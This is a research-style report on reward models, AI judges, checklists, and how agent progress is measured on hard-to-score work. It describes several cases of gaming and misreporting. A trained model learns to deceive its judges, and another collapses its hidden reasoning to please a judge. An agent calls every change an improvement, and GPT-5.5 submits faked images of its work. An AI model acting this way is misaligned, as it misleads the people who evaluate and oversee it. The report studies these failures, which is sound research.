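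In September OpenAI's model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, at a cost in the millions of dollars. The search needed some way to choose among their attempts. No group of specialists could have read everything that so many agents wrote in a week, so programs or models must have done most of the sorting. Scientific American adds that Lean certified the final proof.

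Human ideas may have narrowed the search in this apparent large-scale example of the bitter lesson. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning which method he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. If a search starts with a good hint about where to look, its success is weaker evidence of what computation can do alone.

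### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean checks the theorem as written in Lean, and people still have to make sure it is the theorem they care about. A formal proof may also cover only part of a result. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also conclude that there are infinitely many such spaces.

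Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. The researchers doing this for the exponential time hypothesis, two of whom helped propose it, stressed that others must be able to reconstruct, question and build on the argument.

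In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading a paper that explained the routine preparation at length, then introduced the decisive idea deep in its fourth section as if it were obvious. There was also a Lean proof, but it gave him no understanding. Rewarding a model when Lean accepts its proof does not train it to put the main idea on the first page, and no program can yet measure how many readers will understand the proof.

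## Human ratings, learned judges and rubrics

No program can measure how clear a proof is, but a mathematician can read two versions and say which is clearer. Developers can train a reward model on many such choices and then use it to score millions of answers, after paying people to compare far fewer.

The reward model's score is only an estimate of how people would rate an answer, so it is unclear whether more computation improves the answers. Extra attempts may produce better answers or ones that the reward model overrates.

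### Turning choices into scores

Raters usually choose between two answers instead of giving marks, since one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Training reduces a loss that Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, write as

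$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. If the model gives these answers 2 and 1, it puts the probability of that choice at about 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. A reward model therefore learns from a prediction loss, much as a language model does, but it predicts human judgments.

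At one minute each, 90,000 comparisons take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. After that, scoring another answer takes one run of a network. In the earlier cost formula for answers that people supply, the comparisons are a one-time cost, and $h$ becomes a computing cost that should keep falling.

Unlike the label on a photograph, a comparison covers only two answers, so the reward model has to predict how people would judge all the others. As the language model trains, its answers also become less like the ones people compared.

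### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can trust those guesses. Asking people to check every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices as proxies for the gold model.

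They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$, a language model writes $n$ answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to raise the proxy's score. In both cases the gold model, which played no part in the optimisation, measured the true result.

To put the two methods on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold scores followed

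$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the initial benefit and $\beta$ how quickly it turns into harm. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the first formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
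| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. The proxy's score would keep rising, so it wouldn't show the decline. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

The noisy-selection formula leaves out this kind of fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as much longer ones.

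Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation and led to higher gold scores, which is a real benefit of computation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a later paper, notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a laboratory can't use that study to work out how many new judgments it would need.

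A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the best trade-off. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, and correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

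The obvious remedy is to stop from time to time, ask people about the new answers, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up. Dividing the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds gives

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

If each round instead runs until its own peak, every round adds the same amount, so ten rounds gain ten times as much as one but need ten batches of human judgments. The study didn't test these assumptions, and they must fail at some point. While they hold, progress depends on the supply of new judgments, however much computation is available. By this report's definition, a reward model would then be a scalable signal only within each round.

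### Checklists

A judge with a list of specific things to look for may be harder to mislead than one that gives a general impression. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using a separate checklist, or rubric, for each question. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric requires the right formula, a recommendation of about 150 units rather than the full 780, and an explanation of why a partial correction is safer.

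If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the score is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An answer that meets two essential criteria, each weighted 1, and misses an important one, weighted 0.7, scores 2/2.7, or 0.74. If the only criterion is whether the answer matches a known solution, the score is an ordinary program-checked reward. A second version, which gave a language model the whole checklist and asked for one overall mark, did better in most tests.

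The researchers compared several sources of scores on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test for which doctors wrote the checklists:

| Score used in training | Result on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| A judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |
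| A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models could therefore take over writing checklists, but they wrote better ones when given a good reference answer. Using a larger model didn't make up for a missing reference answer. Without a reference answer, checklists written by a 7-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9%, and those written by a model ten times larger led to 32.7%.

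The HealthBench results may overstate the benefit of checklists, because GPT-4o-mini both applied the checklists in training and graded the main test. The trained model could have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, checklists improved on the plain judge by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. So some of the improvement is real, though probably less than the HealthBench results suggest.

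Checklists can also supplement an existing check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematical training in which checklists penalise faulty steps that a check of the final number would miss. It also cites a study in which training worked better with program-checked rewards for some questions and checklists for others than with either alone.

### Judges that think before they mark

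A conventional reward model produces its number immediately. A reasoning model can work through an answer before marking it, so a laboratory can spend more computation on each judgment. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by training a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a simple program to check. The judges didn't see the correct answers. The researchers then tested the small model on five mathematics contests with known numerical answers:

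| Source of the training score | Average contest score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| The small model as its own judge | 38.8% |
| A 120-billion-parameter judge | 41.3% |
| A 32-billion-parameter judge | 41.9% |
| The same 32-billion-parameter judge after special training | 43.4% |

The last result also beat the 39.6% that the small model reached with a rule-based checker on easier problems with known answers. Because the contests have known solutions, these gains reflect more correct answers, not just higher scores from the learned judge. They are good evidence that a learned judge can sometimes replace an exact check, at least in mathematics.

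The judge's special training still relied on a stronger model. The judge was rewarded for agreeing with the 120-billion-parameter model's labels on the small model's answers. Training it on other models' answers gave slightly worse results than using the untrained judge. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on answers from a model of the same size gave a contest score of 37.8%, a point lower than without the training. So the method transferred judgment from a stronger model to a weaker one, but didn't produce better judgment on its own.

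In the same paper, training worked best when a large general language model checked the answers, which is a small example of the bitter lesson. Some problems have matrices or long formulas as answers, and two correct answers can look quite different. When a hand-written program compared the answers with known solutions, training raised a model's average score over several tests from 13.3% to 16.3%. When the large language model compared them, training raised the score to 31.8%. A judge that is usually right can still do harm if training leads the model to the cases the judge gets wrong. A small verifier built for the purpose agreed with people on 83% of 168 disputed cases, but training with it lowered the score from 13.3% to 9.5%.

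### Fooling the gold standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the 2022 design with newer models. A 120-billion-parameter reasoning model was the gold judge, and smaller judges learned to imitate its scores. When these smaller judges gave scores without reasoning, the gold score again rose and then fell. Increasing their size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally raised the peak and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent the decline.

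Judges that reasoned seemed to solve the problem. Their agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning per mark to 86.0 with 200 tokens and 89.3 with about 980. The judge that used about 980 tokens had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, and the gold scores of the language models it trained kept rising.

The researchers then read 100 answers from the most successful of these models and found that it had learned to deceive judges rather than write better answers. Its answers fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which marks a popular public test. On that test, the model, which has only 8 billion parameters, beat the comparison system about 90% of the time in creative writing. Changing the gold judge's instructions didn't stop the deception.

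Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their formulas might break down once models could manipulate the proxy. The later result also exposes a weakness in both experiments. Researchers can use a gold judge to test how well a smaller judge imitates it, but not whether the gold judge's own marks are right. In this case, people found the problem by reading the answers.

High agreement on ordinary answers did not prevent the gold score from rising and then falling during training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used a checklist but didn't reason had an agreement score of 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's, and training against it still produced this pattern. Agreement is measured on answers that already exist, so it doesn't measure how well a judge scores the new answers that training finds.

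A judge may also miss a problem because it doesn't see the text where the problem occurs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained a language model against a judge that saw its final answers but not its reasoning. When the training also rewarded short reasoning, the average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A more moderate target still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest by more than 25 points. Adding program-checked problems didn't fix this, unlike in the study that the survey of checklists cites. The judge did well on a standard test, but the developers hadn't compared its ratings with the preferences of Indian users, for whom they built the model.

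### Combining many poor judges

Several judges with different weaknesses may be more reliable together than any one of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choosing among many answers to the same question. Its method, Weaver, gives more weight to the more accurate judges.

Suppose half of all answers are correct. Judge A approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and judge B approves 60% and 50%. If A approves an answer and B rejects it, a simple vote is tied. But the odds that the answer is correct are

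$$\frac{0.9}{0.3} \times \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 2.4,$$

or about 71%, because A's opinion is worth much more.

Weaver estimates these approval rates mostly from how often the judges agree. If their mistakes are independent, two judges can agree more often than chance only if both respond to whether the answer is correct. With enough judges, Weaver can work out how accurate each one is from the pattern of agreement. It also needs correct answers for about 1% of the questions, often just five to ten, to estimate how many answers are right overall.

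Weaver chose correctly 87.7% of the time on average when selecting among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a model without special reasoning training. That is about as accurate as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, 14.5% better than taking Llama's first answer and 13.5% better than a majority vote. A 400-million-parameter scorer trained to imitate the combined judges kept 98.7% of their accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

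This method needs only a few human labels, but it depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all prefer long answers, their agreement will make them look accurate. The experiment used the combined score only to choose among a limited set of answers. Training a model against that score would exploit any shared weakness much more heavily.

Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, chose the answer whose final part the model had written with the least uncertainty, without using an outside judge. This worked about as well as a majority vote in mathematics, science and coding, and improved the choice of engineering designs by 20% over a single attempt. They brought in human judgment for difficult medical questions, using experts' checklists to guide the model, because it often started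 from a wrong assumption and its own confidence was least useful there.

### A judge that cannot see the result

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested what happens when a judge can't see the evidence of success. An AI agent edited a website to get more people to sign up, and a simulator calculated the number of signups from features such as the size of the page and the number of steps in the form. The agent couldn't see the number of signups, and it described every change it made as an improvement.

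In one version, the agent itself decided which changes to keep. In another, a stronger model judged the changes. It saw the complete files, every edit and its own earlier decisions, and was told to reject any change without good evidence for it. In the third, the measured number of signups determined which changes were kept.

| Who decided | Accepted changes that reduced signups | Signups at the end (33 at the start) |
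|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 77 |
| The judge | 44% | 87 |
| The measurement | 0% | 113 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, so the judge's errors are more informative. It also rejected 37.5% of the changes that would have helped. In one case it approved a more attractive opening section because it seemed likely to make signing up easier, but the larger page reduced signups by 23.

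The researchers then gave the same judge a task with a visible measure of success. The page had to meet five written requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge now accepted only changes that improved the result.

This was a small pilot, with three runs of six changes for each version. The two tasks differed in difficulty as well as visibility, since counting five features is easier than predicting how visitors will behave. The visitors were simulated, so some of the judge's opinions might have been right about real people. The experiment still shows that careful reading can't reveal a fact that isn't in the text.

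Judges also need access to evidence for more ordinary office tasks. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges' verdicts with people's on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. In one illustration, an assistant says it has updated a budget, but the saved report lists Amazon spending as $1,147, while the account data show $1,832.48. A judge that reads only the assistant's reply can't detect the discrepancy.

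The measure of accuracy was F1, which combines the share of failures a judge finds with the share of its reported failures that are real. A judge that read only the reply scored 0.65. One that used the same underlying model but checked each claim against the files and the record of the assistant's actions scored 0.96. It cost about $3 per task, compared with $0.76 for the judge that read only the reply. But another judge with access to both the files and the record scored only 0.52, so accuracy also depends on where a judge looks and what it accepts as proof.

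### Whether judging is a skill like any other

Someone who favours the compute-and-data reading can treat evaluation as one more task for general methods to learn. Researchers once wrote rules to compare mathematical answers, and a general language model now does it better. Learned judges improve when they are larger or use more computation per judgment, and training a small model with one of them worked better than training it with a conventional reward model. If this continues, the lack of a good score in some fields may be temporary, as the lack of good speech recognition was in 1980.

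The other view is that a judge needs some source of correction outside itself and the model it judges. Without one, the judge and the model can agree more and more while both get further from what people want. The results of Liu and colleagues are the clearest example. A larger gold judge wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to check whether it was giving high scores to bad outputs.

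These positions conflict less than they seem to. More computation can help a judge notice a contradiction, follow a long calculation or search a large set of files, because the evidence is already there. But it doesn't supply evidence of how visitors will react to a new page. If Park and Choi had given their judge the measured results of thousands of earlier changes, it might have learned that large pages drive people away, but somebody would have had to collect those results first.

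The evidence therefore counts against a strict verifiability reading, on which every attempt needs a reliable outcome score. A few correct answers were enough to calibrate Weaver, and a checklist made from one reference answer can be used to score any number of attempts. The evidence supports a weaker version, in which learned judges make it possible to score many more attempts with the same human judgments and real outcomes, but need new ones as the system they judge changes. How many they need is an open question. If a thousand new judgments a year are enough, scoring will hardly limit general methods, but if the number has to grow in proportion to progress, the supply of human judgments will remain the bottleneck.

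An outside measurement can also track the wrong thing. In the website experiment, the agent once removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Signups rose by 7, so the change counted as progress. The judge, which couldn't see the signup count, had objected that the change would only add unverified accounts.

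## Office and research work, where quality is hard to score

A sales director can usually tell a good quarterly report from a poor one, but may not be able to say why, and won't learn for months whether the report led to a better decision. If general methods need a scalable score, they should stop improving on this kind of work, or do worse than systems that people build around a company's own procedures.

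In July 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, suggested that the opposite might happen. *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, an article in his newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams who mapped how their companies really worked. The teams found a lot of duplicated effort and processes whose output nobody used. Organisational theorists describe such companies with a "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers meet more or less by chance.

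Conventional automation is slow in a company like that because somebody has to discover the rules before anyone can program them. Mollick thought AI might make this step unnecessary. A company would define a good sales report, provide enough examples, and train an agent (a system that carries out a task on its own) on the results alone. The agent would work out for itself how to produce a good report, despite the company's disorganized processes.

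Mollick asked two agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent, to graph the best human and computer chess ratings over time. Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude, and its developers had written hundreds of lines of instructions for it, including how to make a to-do list. ChatGPT agent, by Mollick's account, had learned through reinforcement learning based on the quality of its final results. Manus took its rating for Deep Blue from a speculative Reddit discussion, while ChatGPT agent found better sources. When he asked for a working Excel file, ChatGPT agent's worked and Manus's had errors. Mollick didn't claim to know which agent was better overall, but he expected ChatGPT agent to improve faster, since it needed only more chips and examples.

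This was one informal trial, and both agents relied on large general models, so the hand-built part was fairly small. A program can check whether an Excel file works, so not all of the work in this example is hard to score.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Drew Breunig's reply to Mollick, focuses on Mollick's condition that an organisation "can define quality". Most organisations Breunig has dealt with find it very hard to state their objectives clearly. They set measurable targets, and people game them. A former Google employee told him that staff usually set their targets at the end of the first quarter, so they should be sure to include things they had already done. Breunig also points out that a company that has defined quality still has to record the interactions that produce the result. If a customer renews a contract after a chat at a trade fair, the sales database may contain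 only the renewal.

One of Mollick's readers, a consultant to non-profit organisations, added that a meeting that produces nothing may still hold a team together. An agent that learned only from the quality of reports would get no signal to keep such a meeting.

Breunig may be asking for too much when he wants a firm definition. People can train a reward model by picking the better of two reports, even if they can't define a good one. Picking the report that will end up helping the company is much harder.

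### METR's tests of judgment

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that have checkable answers and would take a person about a working week.

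METR also tried tasks that are hard to score, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

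In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) used a collection of rated arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. Once the ratings exist, a program can measure how far a model's scores are from them, much as it compares a speech recogniser's output with a transcript. Rating arguments takes judgment, and the models fell short even though their answers were easy to score in this form.

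In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. Researchers working on a new question have to choose their own evaluation signal, and a model that has always trained against a score someone else chose may have had little practice at this.

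METR (2026) called the later Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". Its main evidence was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget, along with information from Anthropic. The restriction is sensible, but it means METR's clearest evidence of progress comes from the tasks that are easiest to score.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

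OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, covers work that the company's own researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

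The estimates varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

These two figures are not what one would expect if ease of scoring alone determined the results. Serving code can be tested for correctness and timed for speed, while monitoring a training run requires some judgment about what looks wrong, although the loss curve helps a lot. A likely explanation for the poor result on serving code is that the code has to fit into a large existing system, which is difficult however it is scored. The two kinds of task may also differ in length. A shortage of computation seems a less likely explanation, since *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to 23,000 dollars a day on agents.

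People had also selected the tasks beforehand. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still decided which ideas and results to pursue. A researcher who asks an agent to compare two optimisers on a given model has already chosen what to study, which is the part of the work that is hardest to score.

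Even so, agents do less well on this work than METR's chart might suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that Google's model can complete real tasks of up to about nine minutes with 80% success, and OpenAI's can complete tasks of up to an adjusted 16 minutes, as Faisal reports. His estimates from METR's chart and a general capability index were 41 times longer for Google's model and 33 times longer for OpenAI's. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to mark them.

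That is probably part of the reason, but the 80% standard makes the gap look larger. Naam discusses the objection that some assigned tasks are impossible. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. At a 50% standard, impossible tasks matter much less.

### Work that a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on complete freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, the index contains 240 projects from 358 Upwork freelancers in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

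The best agent at launch was Manus, the hand-built system in Mollick's comparison, which did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. Because of US export controls, Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the rest.

CAIS also tried replacing the human graders with AI judges. The judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but inflated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. To grade fairly, a judge has to use the same professional software as the worker, and current agents are bad at that.

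Models do much better on a second test of professional work, OpenAI's GDPval, than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists of shorter assignments from 44 occupations, with the instructions and files included. Professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At the test's launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of the comparisons, and that December OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. These figures are old for this field, but they show rapid improvement on work that no simple program can grade. Much of the difference between the two tests probably comes from GDPval's smaller projects and the context it supplies.

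Epoch AI has tested models on its own office work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They could not necessarily do 65% of the job, because a research plan with a clear question and a sensible budget but no way to get the data would meet two criteria out of three and still be useless. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two then at the top of Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

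### How fast the scores are rising

A field can have low scores and still be improving quickly, so current scores alone can't show whether general methods have stalled. Gains in percentage points are awkward to compare, because going from 2% to 4% doubles the success rate, while going from 48% to 50% barely changes it. Odds are somewhat easier to compare. A success rate of $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 20% means one success for every four failures, or odds of 0.25.

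| Work | Change in success rate | Period | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% to 16.1% | about 8 months | 7.5 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 2 to 4 hours | 23% to 46% | 7 months | 2.9 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 4 to 8 hours | 13% to 35% | 7 months | 3.6 |

On this measure, performance improved faster on freelance projects, where people have to judge every result, than on OpenAI's research tasks. The comparison is rough because the agents on the Remote Labor Index also got better software around the model, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other new models. Still, these results don't look like those of a method that has stalled because it lacks a score.

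Comparing either with METR's checkable tasks is harder. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows nearly fourfold in seven months. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled. The figures are too coarse for a more exact estimate. Naam, using the stricter 80% standard, finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

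Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up in the same way. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no clear acceleration, even though it is also scored automatically, by the accuracy of machine-learning programs that models write. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of test, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If that is right, an available score helps only when a laboratory trains on it or on something similar.

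### General agents against hand-built ones

On the Remote Labor Index, agents with newer models overtook Manus, the leader in 2025. Like Manus, they had hand-built help, so their lead is not clearly a win for general methods. CAIS gave them a "worker-critic loop", in which one agent does the job and a second inspects the result as a demanding client would. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots, compares them with the client's instructions and sends the work back until it approves the result or the money runs out.

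Researchers wrote that procedure, so it is human knowledge about how to work. But it contains nothing about architecture or animation, and it improves with more computation. This makes it closer to the search Sutton recommends than to a firm's manual for making sales reports. It resembles the tree search in AlphaGo Zero, which people also programmed.

A fair comparison would give two agents the same model, budget and assignments. One would follow a workflow designed by the company's staff, and the other would receive only the goal. Graders would judge the results without knowing which agent produced them. Neither Mollick's trial nor the Remote Labor Index did this. For now, the claim that general agents beat hand-built workflows in offices rests mostly on how quickly models improve. But a better model can also improve a workflow, so rising scores alone don't show that general agents do better.

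Breunig recommends mixing in custom rules where they make a system cheaper or more reliable. This may be good advice for a company that needs something working by next month. Sutton never denied that hand-built knowledge helps in the short term, so the company's success wouldn't refute him.

### Where the improvement comes from

Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the summary of a conference talk, describes a "verification asymmetry", with rapid gains in mathematics and code but limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. As evidence of the gap between agents and real work, it cites the original score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, but the best agent has since scored more than six times that. It also reports another test in which 70 to 80% of agents' failures on tasks with images came from visual perception, not reasoning. If an agent can't see that two walls in its drawing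 don't meet, it will fail an architecture project for reasons that have little to do with how hard the project is to grade.

Transfer is one of several possible explanations for the improvement since then. A model that learned to keep track of a long calculation or find its own bugs could use the same habits when it writes a market analysis. This would explain why performance on METR's hard-to-score evaluation task improved while laboratories were training heavily on checkable problems. But the laboratories were also training on rubrics and human preferences, so the timing alone doesn't show that transfer caused the improvement.

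Imitation of human work surely explains why models can write a respectable report, because the web contains many reports. It explains a sixfold rise in eight months less well, unless text prediction improved enough in that time to cause it. Imitation should also help least with skills that leave few written traces. For example, a published paper describes the experiment that worked but seldom the ones the researchers considered and dropped.

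Better judges are a third possible explanation for the rise, and CAIS believes that its critic allowed agents to turn a larger budget into better work. A critic could help even though AI judges were too generous to replace the human graders, because it only has to detect whether the current version has a fault that the agent should fix, not estimate how many projects a client would accept. AI judges also ranked the models roughly correctly. But CAIS changed the models, the budgets and the loop between its first and latest results, so the rise doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

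Finally, a task that is hard to score as a whole may contain many parts that are easy to score. A web application either starts or crashes, the dimensions of a machine part either match the client's drawing or don't, and a program can add up the columns of a budget. An agent can run such checks itself before it submits its work. If these easily scored parts were the main reason for progress, data analysis and web development should have improved much more than animation or music. Results for each field of the Remote Labor Index, with and without the critic, would be a good test of this.

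The last two explanations fit the verifiability reading, since in both the agent gets an evaluation signal, although that signal doesn't show whether a client will pay. Imitation and transfer fit it less well. Imitation doesn't need outcome scores. As for transfer, if training on school mathematics makes a model better at planning research, then general methods need scalable scores somewhere, but not in the field where they succeed.

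### How much of the gap is measurement

METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review, in a comment Faisal quotes, that such tasks are by their nature "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR had only a few judgment tasks, and most of its figures for how long people would take on the new tasks are estimates. If a model succeeds at two tasks out of ten one year and four out of ten the next, the difference could easily be luck.

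An all-or-nothing standard can also hide steady progress. Suppose a client has ten independent requirements and rejects the work if any one is missing. A model that meets each requirement 69% of the time will satisfy the client on about 2.5% of projects, and at 83% it will satisfy the client on about 16%. The success rates of 2.5% and 16% are the first and latest top scores on the Remote Labor Index. The ten requirements are invented, but they show how an agent could do much of the work well and still score close to zero, and how a moderate improvement could then look like a breakthrough.

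Graders' mistakes make quality even harder to measure. If a new model's work is better than the old one's in 80% of pairs, but graders choose wrongly a quarter of the time, they will prefer the new model's work in only 65% of pairs.

Measuring performance on long tasks is expensive even when the answers are checkable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. When tasks are hard to score, specialists must also grade the results. Researchers will therefore tend to have small samples in the fields where the verifiability reading predicts slow progress.

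Measuring progress on checkable tasks is also difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

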